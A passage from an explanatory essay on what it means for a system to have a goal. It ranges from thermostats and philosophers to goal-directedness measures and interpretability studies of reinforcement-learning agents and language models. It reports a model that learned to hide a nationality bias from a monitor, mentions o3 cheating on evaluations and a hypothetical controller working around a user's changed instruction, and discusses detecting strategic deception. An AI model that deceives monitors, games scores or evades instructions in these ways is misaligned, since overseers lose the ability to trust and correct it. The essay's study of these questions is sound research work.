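Theories also disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) collects five conditions from them. The state may have to carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or owe its role to a process of selection. The first condition is the easiest to meet, since even smoke carries information about fire, though it doesn't guide anything the fire does.

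The plain thermostat's setting is inside the device and helps control the boiler, so it meets a minimal version of the requirement. It fails Dickinson's test because nothing in it represents that boilers warm rooms. The scheduling thermostat stores "22:00, 17 °C", which specifies an action but not an outcome that would make the action worthwhile. In this respect it resembles a rat pressing a lever out of habit.

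Whether the reward-trained controller passes depends on how it learns. A *model-free* system stores a score for each action in each situation, based on the rewards that have followed it. A *model-based* system predicts what each action will lead to and then evaluates the result. Suppose the landlord starts paying for the gas, and an engineer removes the points for a low bill. The model-based controller can recalculate and leave the heating on that night. The model-free one will keep turning it down until enough new nights have changed its scores. The two may have behaved identically all winter, but only the model-based controller represents the outcome that turning the heating down is meant to achieve.

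The assistant has the mother's request in its text and may write out a plan for carrying it out. Experiments can test whether those words guide what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but think it remains open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires.

### What a thing is supposed to do

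To say that a stuck thermostat is failing, we need to know what it is *supposed* to do, which we can learn from its function but not from an internal representation alone. Okasha illustrates the difference between a function and a goal with the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day in response to light. Wright took the goal of this movement to be constant light, since the plankton follow an artificial lamp, and its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, suggesting that the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, but agrees that function and goal can differ. Similarly, a thermostat with a lamp underneath keeps its sensor at 17 °C but fails in its function of keeping the family comfortable.

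Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains a thing's function by its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in someone whose heart is too damaged to pump. Selection can also give functions to internal states, including the function of representing something.

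The plain thermostat gets its function from its designers' purposes. So does the scheduling thermostat, though its designers left the family to set the times. Training is more like natural selection, because it keeps the internal settings that led to high scores and changes those that didn't. The reward-trained controller could therefore have functions that no engineer specifically gave it.

What a system was trained on does not fully describe what it does. Language models first learn to predict the next word, but developers later train them for other things. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for concluding that predicting the next word is a model's only function because the model learned it first. The controller's engineers rewarded it only for points, but the useful facts about it may be that one part tracks the bedroom's temperature and another anticipates the morning.

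### Dretske's argument from learning

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), also relies on history, but he requires the system itself to have learned. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some internal states indicate things. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, so the bend indicates the temperature.
2. Explaining why the boiler came on tonight is different from explaining why the strip controls the boiler at all. It came on tonight because the room cooled and the strip closed a switch. That doesn't tell us why the switch is connected to the boiler rather than to the doorbell.
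3. For a system to act for reasons of its own, what an internal state indicates has to help explain how that state came to control the system's behaviour. Otherwise its meaning does no work. The strip would close the switch by bending even if the bend indicated nothing.
4. In a built thermostat, the strip controls the boiler because an engineer knew what the bend indicates and connected the wires accordingly. What it indicates is part of the explanation, but only by way of the engineer's knowledge.
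5. In an animal that learns from results, nobody else's knowledge is needed. Suppose a lever delivers food only while a light is on. At first the light has no effect on how often a rat presses. Because pressing pays off when the light is on and not when it is off, the internal state that the light produces gradually comes to trigger pressing. It does so because it indicates that food is available. If it had indicated nothing about food, the connection would not have formed.
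6. The meaning of the rat's internal state therefore helps to explain the rat's behaviour, so the rat presses for a reason of its own. Its goal is the food, since food is the result that strengthened the connection. Dretske identifies the rat's desire for food with the state inside it that makes food rewarding.

Behaviourists had already connected learning with purpose. *Explanation, teleology, and operant behaviorism* (1976) examines B. F. Skinner's claim that behaviour learned from its consequences "is essentially the field of purpose", and finds limited support for it. Dretske adds a reason why this kind of learning should matter. He also excludes inborn reflexes, which Millikan would count among things with functions. A reflex controls an animal's behaviour because of what happened to its ancestors, not because of anything the animal has learned.

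The reward-trained controller can pass Dretske's test. Suppose it receives readings from ten sensors around the house, and the engineers don't know where each one is. The controller earns points when the bedroom is at 17 °C, so during training the readings from the bedroom sensor gain influence over the boiler. If the installer had swapped that sensor with the cellar's before training, the other sensor would have gained the influence instead. The sensor controls the boiler because it indicates the bedroom's temperature, and no engineer had to know that it does.

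The scheduling thermostat is harder to classify. In this house, a clock reading of 22:00 came to turn the heating down, and the engineers couldn't have known that time in advance. But this happened because the family turned the dial at 22:00, not because turning the heating down had good results.

Patrick Butlin takes up this difference in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), which compares systems that learn from examples of correct outputs with systems that learn from reward. He argues that both meet Dretske's criteria, because both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but that only the reward-trained systems are agents. They learn from the consequences of their outputs, so they can make use of how one action affects the situations they face later. For example, a controller might learn to start the boiler at 05:00, even though this earns no reward at the time, because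 the house is then warm at 07:00. A system that only learns the right setting for each hour from examples never has to take account of the effects of its own settings.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin adds a second distinction. Reward-trained systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but those that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. The model-based controller would therefore rank above the model-free one, as it does on Dickinson's definition. Language models learn first from examples and then, in many cases, from reward, so they don't fall neatly on either side of these distinctions.

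### Who chose the reward, and when did the learning stop?

One objection to counting the controller is that its engineers decided what earns points, so any goal it has is really theirs. Dretske can answer that rats didn't choose to find food rewarding either. Natural selection made it rewarding, and they still press the lever for reasons of their own. Choosing the reward determines which results the system learns to produce. It doesn't supply the knowledge of which sensor indicates the bedroom's temperature, and on Dretske's account what matters is where that connection comes from.

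This is convincing for the ten unlabelled sensors, but other cases are less clear. An engineer who checked the bedroom every morning and adjusted the connections by hand would be doing the same job as someone wiring a thermostat, only much more slowly. People who rate a chatbot's answers are somewhere in between, because they can recognise a good answer but don't know which internal states produced it.

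Another objection is that many systems stop learning before anyone uses them. The company may fix the controller's settings at the factory and sell the controller without the training program. Dretske can reply that the system only needs to have learned in the past. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe his view, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of the learning period. Someone who learned at six to come in when it thunders can still do so for a reason at forty, even if they have learned nothing about thunder since.

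Copying is a harder case for Dretske. Suppose the company trains one controller and copies its software into 10,000 others. In each home, the sensor controls the boiler because the company copied that connection. The device itself has never learned anything, so the connection looks a lot like an inborn reflex. Dretske could say that the software is a single thing that learned once and now runs in 10,000 places, or that a copy keeps the original's reasons, much as a person keeps her reasons overnight. Both answers seem reasonable, but they make it harder to explain why an inherited reflex shouldn't count as well. The problem affects nearly every language model, since users almost always deal with copies.

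A controller without its training program may also lack a desire in Dretske's sense. The rat still has something inside it that makes food rewarding, but once the points are gone, nothing in the controller makes a cool bedroom rewarding. Its sensors still control the boiler because cool bedrooms once earned points. This behavior is closer to a habit than to a goal, unless the controller also represents the result and evaluates it.

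### Borrowed meaning

Searle would say that none of this gives a machine a goal. He distinguishes *original* meaning, which a person's thoughts have in themselves, from *derived* meaning, which people give to other things. The word "cold" on a thermostat's display has only derived meaning, and so does every symbol inside a computer. At most, we can describe a thermostat *as if* it had beliefs, just as we might say that a dry lawn is thirsty.

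His best-known argument for this, from 1980, is the *Chinese room*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, but the man understands neither. Searle concludes that following a program, as the man does, can't be enough for understanding. If he is right, an assistant can write "I'll keep the bedroom cool" without meaning anything by it.

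One reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man, who is only part of it, doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head and still not understand. Others want to connect the symbols to the world through cameras and motors. Searle answers that the man would then just receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. This seems weaker as a reply to Dretske, who never claimed that something inside the system reads its states and knows where they came from. Nothing inside a rat reads the state that the light produces, either. Dretske's account depends on how that state came to control the rat's behaviour.

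Dennett argues that our own meaning is borrowed too. He imagines someone who wants to be frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with situations that its builder never foresaw, so it needs plans of its own. By Searle's standard, its goals are still the builder's. But Dennett holds that natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes, so if this origin means the robot has no goals of its own, people have none either.

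Searle can reply that natural selection has no mind, so it has no meaning to pass on. That is true, but it implies that human meaning came from a process that had none, which makes it harder to rule out that training could produce meaning too. Searle himself thinks meaning depends on what brains do and is tied to consciousness. Someone who agrees will deny that any of the four heating systems has a goal of its own, however it learned, unless it is conscious.

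### Knowing what she wants and wanting it

Suppose the heating goes down at 22:00, as the mother wanted. The accounts give different answers about whose goal was being pursued.

| Account | Whose goal was it? |
|---|---|
| Feedback | The system's, if it was correcting an error. Nobody's reason for choosing the target matters. |
| Intentional stance | Anyone's whose behaviour the goal helps to predict, which may include both the mother and the system. |
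| Dispositions | The system's, if it would act in other ways to get the same result. It makes no difference who gave it the goal. |
| Internal representation | The system's, if a represented outcome guided its choice. If it only followed a stored instruction, the goal was the family's. |
| Selected function | The designers' or the family's for a built device. Training can give a system functions of its own. |
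| Learning from results | The engineer's for a built thermostat, and the system's own if it learned from what its actions led to. |
| Original meaning | The mother's. The system has only what people lend it. |

For a system that serves somebody, we also have to distinguish having a goal from representing someone else's. The scheduling thermostat does neither when it copies the mother's adjustments, because it stores a time and a temperature but nothing about what she wants.

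A company that sells electric blankets might have a program that correctly predicts that a user wants her bedroom cooler, then shows her an advertisement for blankets. The program represents her goal, perhaps in great detail, but it isn't trying to cool her bedroom. Inverse planning produces this kind of representation.

The difference lies in how each system uses the representation. Suppose we change the entry from "she wants it cooler" to "she wants it warmer" in both the blanket program and the assistant. The blanket program will start advertising blankets to her, because she is more likely to buy one. The assistant will turn up the heating. The assistant chooses its actions to bring about what she wants, whereas the blanket program uses the same information to sell things.

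Even so, the assistant may keep the bedroom cool only because the person wants it cool. The machine in an assistance game has the goal of giving her whatever she wants, so if she starts to shiver and changes her mind, it has no reason to keep the room cool. A controller that had acquired a cool bedroom as its own goal would still have a reason, and if it were capable enough, it might look for ways around her new instruction. Rewarding a system for cool bedrooms could produce either kind of machine, and the two would behave alike for as long as she wanted the room cool.

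## Can we tell from the outside whether a system has a goal?

Finding a reward function that a system's behaviour maximises is no evidence that the system has a goal, because such a function always exists. Whatever the system does, we can write a reward function that gives a point for doing exactly that and nothing for anything else. For example, a stopped clock maximises a reward function that gives a point for standing still.

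In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts with the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose you money. A family that would pay a penny to go from 19 °C to 18 °C, another to go from 18 °C to 17 °C, and a third to go from 17 °C back to 19 °C could repeat the cycle until it had no money left. Anyone who wants to avoid this should assign consistent numbers to outcomes and maximise the expected total. The argument concludes that a very capable AI would presumably do so, and would therefore pursue goals.

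Shah objected to the last step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates his point by noting that even a creature that just twitches maximises some reward function. A second AI Impacts article, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that any history of behaviour is consistent for a system that ranks that history above all others.

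The first article still holds, as its title suggests, that consistency pushes systems towards goals. That is plausible when developers reward results, since a controller rewarded for cool bedrooms is unlikely to end up twitching. But in that case the training gives us the reason to expect a goal, and the existence of a matching reward function adds no evidence. To say something informative about a system's goal, we need a test that some systems would fail.

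### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The same object can fit both descriptions, so they ask which one makes its behaviour more probable. If the two start out equally likely,

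$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

The first probability is an average over a list of possible goals, and the second is an average over a list of possible rules. This is inverse planning with the added possibility that the system had no plan. Because the probabilities of the rules must sum to one, a long list leaves little for each rule, so a simple goal can still be more probable than a complicated rule that fits the behavior perfectly.

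A simple thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short descriptions of what it does. Describing AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as wanting to win is much easier than listing the numbers in its network.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. As a device, it chose each move according to its last move and whatever was in front of it. Their reported likelihoods imply these odds:

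| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and an aimless triangle would probably never have got there. When the triangle moved at random, neither description fitted well, but the method still favoured a device because it includes no third possibility.

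The answer also depends heavily on the list of goals. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If agents could have only one fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, as Baker and colleagues had done for their aliens, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent.

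Another weakness is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but only by accident.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

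Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time, these numbers swap. A mouse that has had time to notice will set off to the left, which shows that it had been choosing right because that was more likely to get it the cheese. This experiment differs from outcome devaluation in that it changes which action is more likely to produce a result, rather than how much the animal values that result.

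Suppose an electrician reverses the heating control in the family's house, so that the "on" signal turns the boiler off and the "off" signal turns it on. When the room drops below 17 °C, a plain thermostat signals "on", the boiler stops, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps signalling "on" indefinitely. The thermostat alone isn't an agent. But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring.

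The scheduling thermostat lowers its setting at 22:00 as usual, which now starts the boiler and heats the bedroom. The family discovers that turning the ring up cools the house, and after a few nights the thermostat learns to raise its setting at 22:00. Its policy now suits the new wiring, but only because the family adapted first. If they had gone away for a month, the thermostat would have kept lowering its setting every night, however hot the bedroom became.

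A reward-trained controller whose settings were fixed at the factory also carries on as before. If an engineer restarts its training with the same points for a cool bedroom, it gradually learns the opposite commands. On this definition, the controller and its training together are an agent, but the finished controller on its own isn't. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reward, and conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Dretske would be more willing to credit the finished controller with goals, because on his account it can keep the reasons it acquired in training.

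An assistant built on a language model might pass without retraining. If it sent the command to cool the bedroom, checked the temperature, found it rising and tried the opposite command, it would have adapted by itself.

The same kind of experiment can separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it uses as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Suppose a controller has learned to save gas, and the landlord then starts charging a flat fee. If the retrained controller no longer responds to how much gas the boiler burns, it had been saving gas only to lower the bill.

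This test can reveal influence that designers meant to avoid. One proposal was to reward recommender systems for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase their reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies usually build such models from past clicks, which partly reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people began to react differently, the model would change, and so would the policy the system learned from it. By their test, the system would therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

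The definition has problems of its own. The goal it identifies depends on which variables the researchers include. If they measure the bedroom's temperature but not the family's comfort, temperature will look like the final goal even if only comfort earns points. The method also treats the person and the robot in an assistance game as a single agent, because they share a reward. Its guarantees assume that a system responds to each change in the best possible way. A controller with the goal of cooling the bedroom would fail the test for lack of knowledge if it couldn't work out that someone had reversed the wiring, even though it had the goal.

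### A score for goal-directedness

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which pursuing some outcome explains a system's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give it a number instead of sorting systems into agents and everything else. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the answer to a simple question: how much better can we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given reward function than by guessing at random? For a single decision,

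$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where n is the number of possible actions and the average is over the actions the system really takes. P_β is the noisy-rational model's prediction, and the formula uses whichever value of β predicts best. For several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a bedroom is equally likely to be too warm or too cold each evening, and a controller can switch the boiler on or off. The right choice earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. If the controller is right 80% of the time, the best β is about 0.69, which makes the model predict the right choice with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms,

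$$\text{MEG} = 0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

MacDermott and colleagues get the same result for a mouse that goes towards its cheese 80% of the time. A controller that was always right would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that chose by tossing a coin would score 0. Doubling all the points doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

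The trivialisation problem still affects this measure if the reward function can refer to a system's own actions, because every system that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score. We would therefore learn very little by measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes. To avoid the problem, researchers have to measure how far a system is directed towards something outside itself, such as the temperature of the bedroom.

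The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a simulated world with a cliff and a strong wind, the best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 for that goal. The best policy scored only 16.8 when any of three squares counted as success, because many other policies would also have done well. For the same reason, heating that keeps a house between 5 °C and 30 °C in May gives little evidence of a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the reward function that predicted best, the average score stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than its official one.

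A controller that always makes the wrong choice also scores 0.69. The formula allows β to be negative, so a system that reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving worse-than-random performance a minus sign would fix this. A harder problem to fix is that the score may be misleadingly low if the researchers measure only the temperature when the controller is really keeping the gas bill down. A low score therefore means little evidence of a goal, not evidence that there is none.

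MEG also covers only the situations that a system normally meets. Two almost identical controllers can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. A high score from ordinary nights also can't show whether the goal is a cool bedroom or a cool sensor, because the two usually occur together. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score again after changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, but leave this for later work.

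### Do language models try as hard as they can?

A system can do badly because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

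A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can. If it reaches 16 cm, its score is 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

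The blocks were simulated and between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well when building, then compared those heights with the heights of the towers it built.

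They used the same approach for three other tasks. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and a Wikipedia passage interrupted one update in five. The last task combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks before it could plan. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

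Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

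The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below its ability.

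These results describe models from early 2025. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. Today's agents may well be more persistent. The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks, and it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly might stop measuring because it was pursuing that goal instead.

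### Wanting something else or believing something else

Another explanation for a model measuring each block only once is that it might want the tallest tower and believe one measurement is accurate enough. As with the thermostat wired backwards, we can explain almost any action by pairing a different want with a different belief. If the assistant turns the heating up after the mother asks for a cooler bedroom, it may want the room warm, or it may want the room cool and believe that somebody has reversed the control.

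With people, we can often settle such questions by looking at what they do elsewhere. Someone who believes that the control is reversed will probably say so when asked and still believe it in the next room. This is less reliable with language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model seems to believe. Suppose an assistant tells the father that the pipes are safe from frost, and later, in a conversation that opens with a story about a burst pipe, tells the mother that they aren't. The contradictory answers alone don't show whether it was deceiving one of them or saying what it believed in each conversation.

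Smith and colleagues are interested in *strategic deception*, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Recognising it requires knowing what a system believes and wants. They think this is difficult at best for current language models, and that there may sometimes be no single right answer.

The problem has been compared to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation looks more likely. In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically.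 It may have been planning to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a reflex of writing more harshly about some nationalities.

Smith and colleagues recommend putting a model into closely related situations in which it should believe different things, and seeing how its behaviour changes. An engineer could tell the assistant in one test that the control is reversed and in another that it is normal. If the assistant chooses opposite commands and the bedroom would end up cool in both cases, a false belief explains its earlier behaviour better than a wish for a warm room. But this conclusion assumes that the message changed only what the assistant believed about the wiring, and not, for example, what it took its task to be.

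### Looking inside

MacDermott and colleagues see the weaknesses of their measure as a reason to look inside systems. If researchers could work out what algorithm a network has learned, they might find out which outcomes it pursues without guessing what to measure. Their answer might also hold in situations nobody had tested. Studies that probe trained networks for goals have begun to do this. Looking inside could also expose a machine like Block's, which takes its replies from a database and would not be detected through conversation alone.

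However, we can't tell what an internal state represents just by observing it. Suppose an engineer finds a number inside the controller that rises whenever the bedroom gets too warm. It could be an estimate of the temperature, a measure of how far the room is from a goal, or a prediction of the controller's next command. To find out, she has to change the number and see what the controller does. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about deception detectors that read a model's internal state. To check such a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and they can't label these without first judging what the model believed and wanted.

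This is a good reason not to treat internal findings as a replacement for behavioural evidence, but they are still useful. Changing the number is an experiment the engineer couldn't run from outside, and the result may rule out explanations that fitted all of the controller's earlier behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by measuring how well goals defined over a network's internal states predict its behaviour.

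A family trying to infer its thermostat's goal faces the same problem as a thermostat trying to infer what the family wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits any reward function if we assume nothing about how a system chooses, and this applies to machines as well as people. In some ways the family's task is easier, because an engineer can reverse the thermostat's wiring, retrain it, run copies of it through a thousand simulated winters and examine its insides. But the shared assumptions that help people judge what others want may not hold for a thermostat that learned from a score, and could easily mislead the family.

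## What does the evidence show about goals in trained systems?

The clearest evidence comes from small neural networks that play simple video games. Researchers can redesign these games so that two possible goals lead to different behaviour, and they can change a network's internal state while it plays.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to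 the end.

They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The cheating that METR observed in o3 is different because it could earn a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent scored badly even though its designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted.

The cause is an ambiguity like the one in inverse reinforcement learning. During training, heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish between them. Suppose a heating controller earns points for keeping the bedroom at 17 °C, and the bedroom is the coldest room in every house used for training. The controller may learn to bring the coldest room to 17 °C instead. In a house with a colder cellar, it will then run the boiler until the cellar reaches 17 °C, however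 hot the bedroom gets.

A little variety in training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then trained an agent with the coin placed randomly in the last fifth of the level, and that agent could find coins anywhere in the level.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the ones it already had.

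### A goal or a reflex?

The CoinRun agent might have learned a rule like "press right, and jump if anything is in the way", rather than a goal of reaching the end of the level. Such a rule would have produced much the same behaviour in training.

One experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives this reading some support. The agent was trained with an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and so guided the actor's learning. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

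The agent therefore wasn't trying to reach the wall. "Move right" fits its behaviour better, but no outcome would count as achieving that goal, so it is hard to distinguish from a reflex. Dickinson's definition of a goal-directed process requires a representation of the outcome's current value. The part of this agent that estimated value assigned a high value to the wall, but the agent's moves didn't follow that estimate. The actor, the part that chose the moves, could have contained some valuation of its own, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it did.

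The agent also seems to have pursued the coin only weakly. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a baseline got the coin 55.5% of the time and that a standard agent outperformed it by only 3.63%. This advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

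Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method for judging whether behavior comes from an agent or a device, but only in a small grid world. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from an agent when the path led competently to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 when the path got stuck because the starting point had moved. In that small world, the method can therefore distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. The calculation quickly becomes too large for games like CoinRun, so it doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent had a goal.

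### Moving the cheese inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. This behaviour is harder to explain as a reflex, because the way to a corner of a maze often leads away from it first.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these networks. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right-hand five-by-five squares, and its behaviour was more mixed. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose at a junction between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the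 walk, so cheese just behind a wall attracted it more than the route would suggest. The researchers conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts.

They then looked for the cheese's location in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. In 11 of the grids, high values marked where the cheese was.

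To find out whether the network used these grids, the researchers replaced their contents with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence behaviour mostly through the location they mark.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only one of the 32,768 numbers, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers could not send it everywhere, and places far from its usual path to the top right were especially difficult. In small mazes without cheese, the agent's typical probability of taking each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one number and 0.695 when they edited all 11 grids. Putting real cheese on the square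 worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

This is good evidence of a goal in the internal-representation sense, because part of the network specifies a place and helps steer the agent there. If the agent had only a reflex to go up and right, there would be no marked location to edit. But the experiment doesn't show that the network represents cheese as worth having, since even a homing missile contains a state that specifies where it will go.

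### Plans in a puzzle game

An agent that plans has to represent both its goal and what its actions will lead to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these representations in an agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

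Bush and colleagues' model-free agent had no built-in model of the game, but its network processed every position three times before each move, so it could in principle learn to plan. They say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results in choosing what to do.

The researchers began with *probes*, small programs that learn to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square on the board, a probe could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only a picture of the board did much worse, so the network had already computed much of the route.

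The agent's planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate as it processed the position further. The agent started to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the researchers could reliably read its plans with probes.

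To test whether the plans caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers edited its activations to mark the short route as one it would never take, and the first step of the long route as one it would take. The table compares how often the agent solved the level the long way after these edits and after random edits of a similar size.

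| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random edits | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
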